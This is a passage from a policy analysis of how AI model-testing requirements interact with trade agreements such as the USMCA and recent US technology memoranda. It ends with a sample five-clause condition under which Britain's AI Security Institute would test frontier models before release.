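None of those tariffs is a response to an AI safety rule, but the US government has begun to treat related policies as trade barriers. Its 2026 report on foreign barriers listed Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud, which would keep government data on systems beyond the reach of foreign law. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, Appleton sees tension between Canada's commitment to evaluate AI models and the USMCA. As of mid-October 2026, the agreement's digital chapter had not changed, and ICPA had found no formal proposal on model weights.

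Recent American deals with other hosts offer mixed support for such conditions. The technology memoranda that the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025 promise cooperation between official AI testing bodies, which a host could cite in defence of testing. But South Korea also promised in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Washington reportedly suspended the British deal that December over wider trade disputes, including one over Britain's digital services tax. Such a memorandum therefore gives a host little protection if the two governments are in dispute over something else.

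### Drafting a condition that survives

The British government could reduce most of these risks by wording the testing condition like this:

> 1. This condition applies to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whoever developed it and wherever the developer is based.
> 2. At least 30 days before releasing a model, the developer shall let the AI Security Institute test it on the developer's own computers. The developer may release the model after 30 days, whether or not the Institute has finished.
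> 3. The Institute may not routinely demand source code or weights. If it has reason to suspect a serious danger in a particular model, it may open an examination of that model and inspect its source code and weights on the developer's premises.
> 4. The Institute shall keep what it learns confidential, use it only to assess safety and security, and exclude anyone who works for a competitor.
> 5. The Institute shall accept an equivalent evaluation by another government's testing body.

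Clause 1 uses computing power as a rough measure of capability. A list of dangerous capabilities would match the purpose more closely, but a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the condition applied. Clause 3 follows the exception in the USMCA, so Canada could use the same wording.

Clause 5 lets the government answer the argument that a less restrictive measure was available. It could also make the condition easier for Washington to accept, since developers would not have to repeat tests on a model that the American institute had already tested. The government should publish its reasons when it adopts the condition, including the evidence for the threshold and the harms it expects testing to prevent. If it first gives a security rationale after a company has sued, it is much less likely to persuade a tribunal that it acted in good faith.
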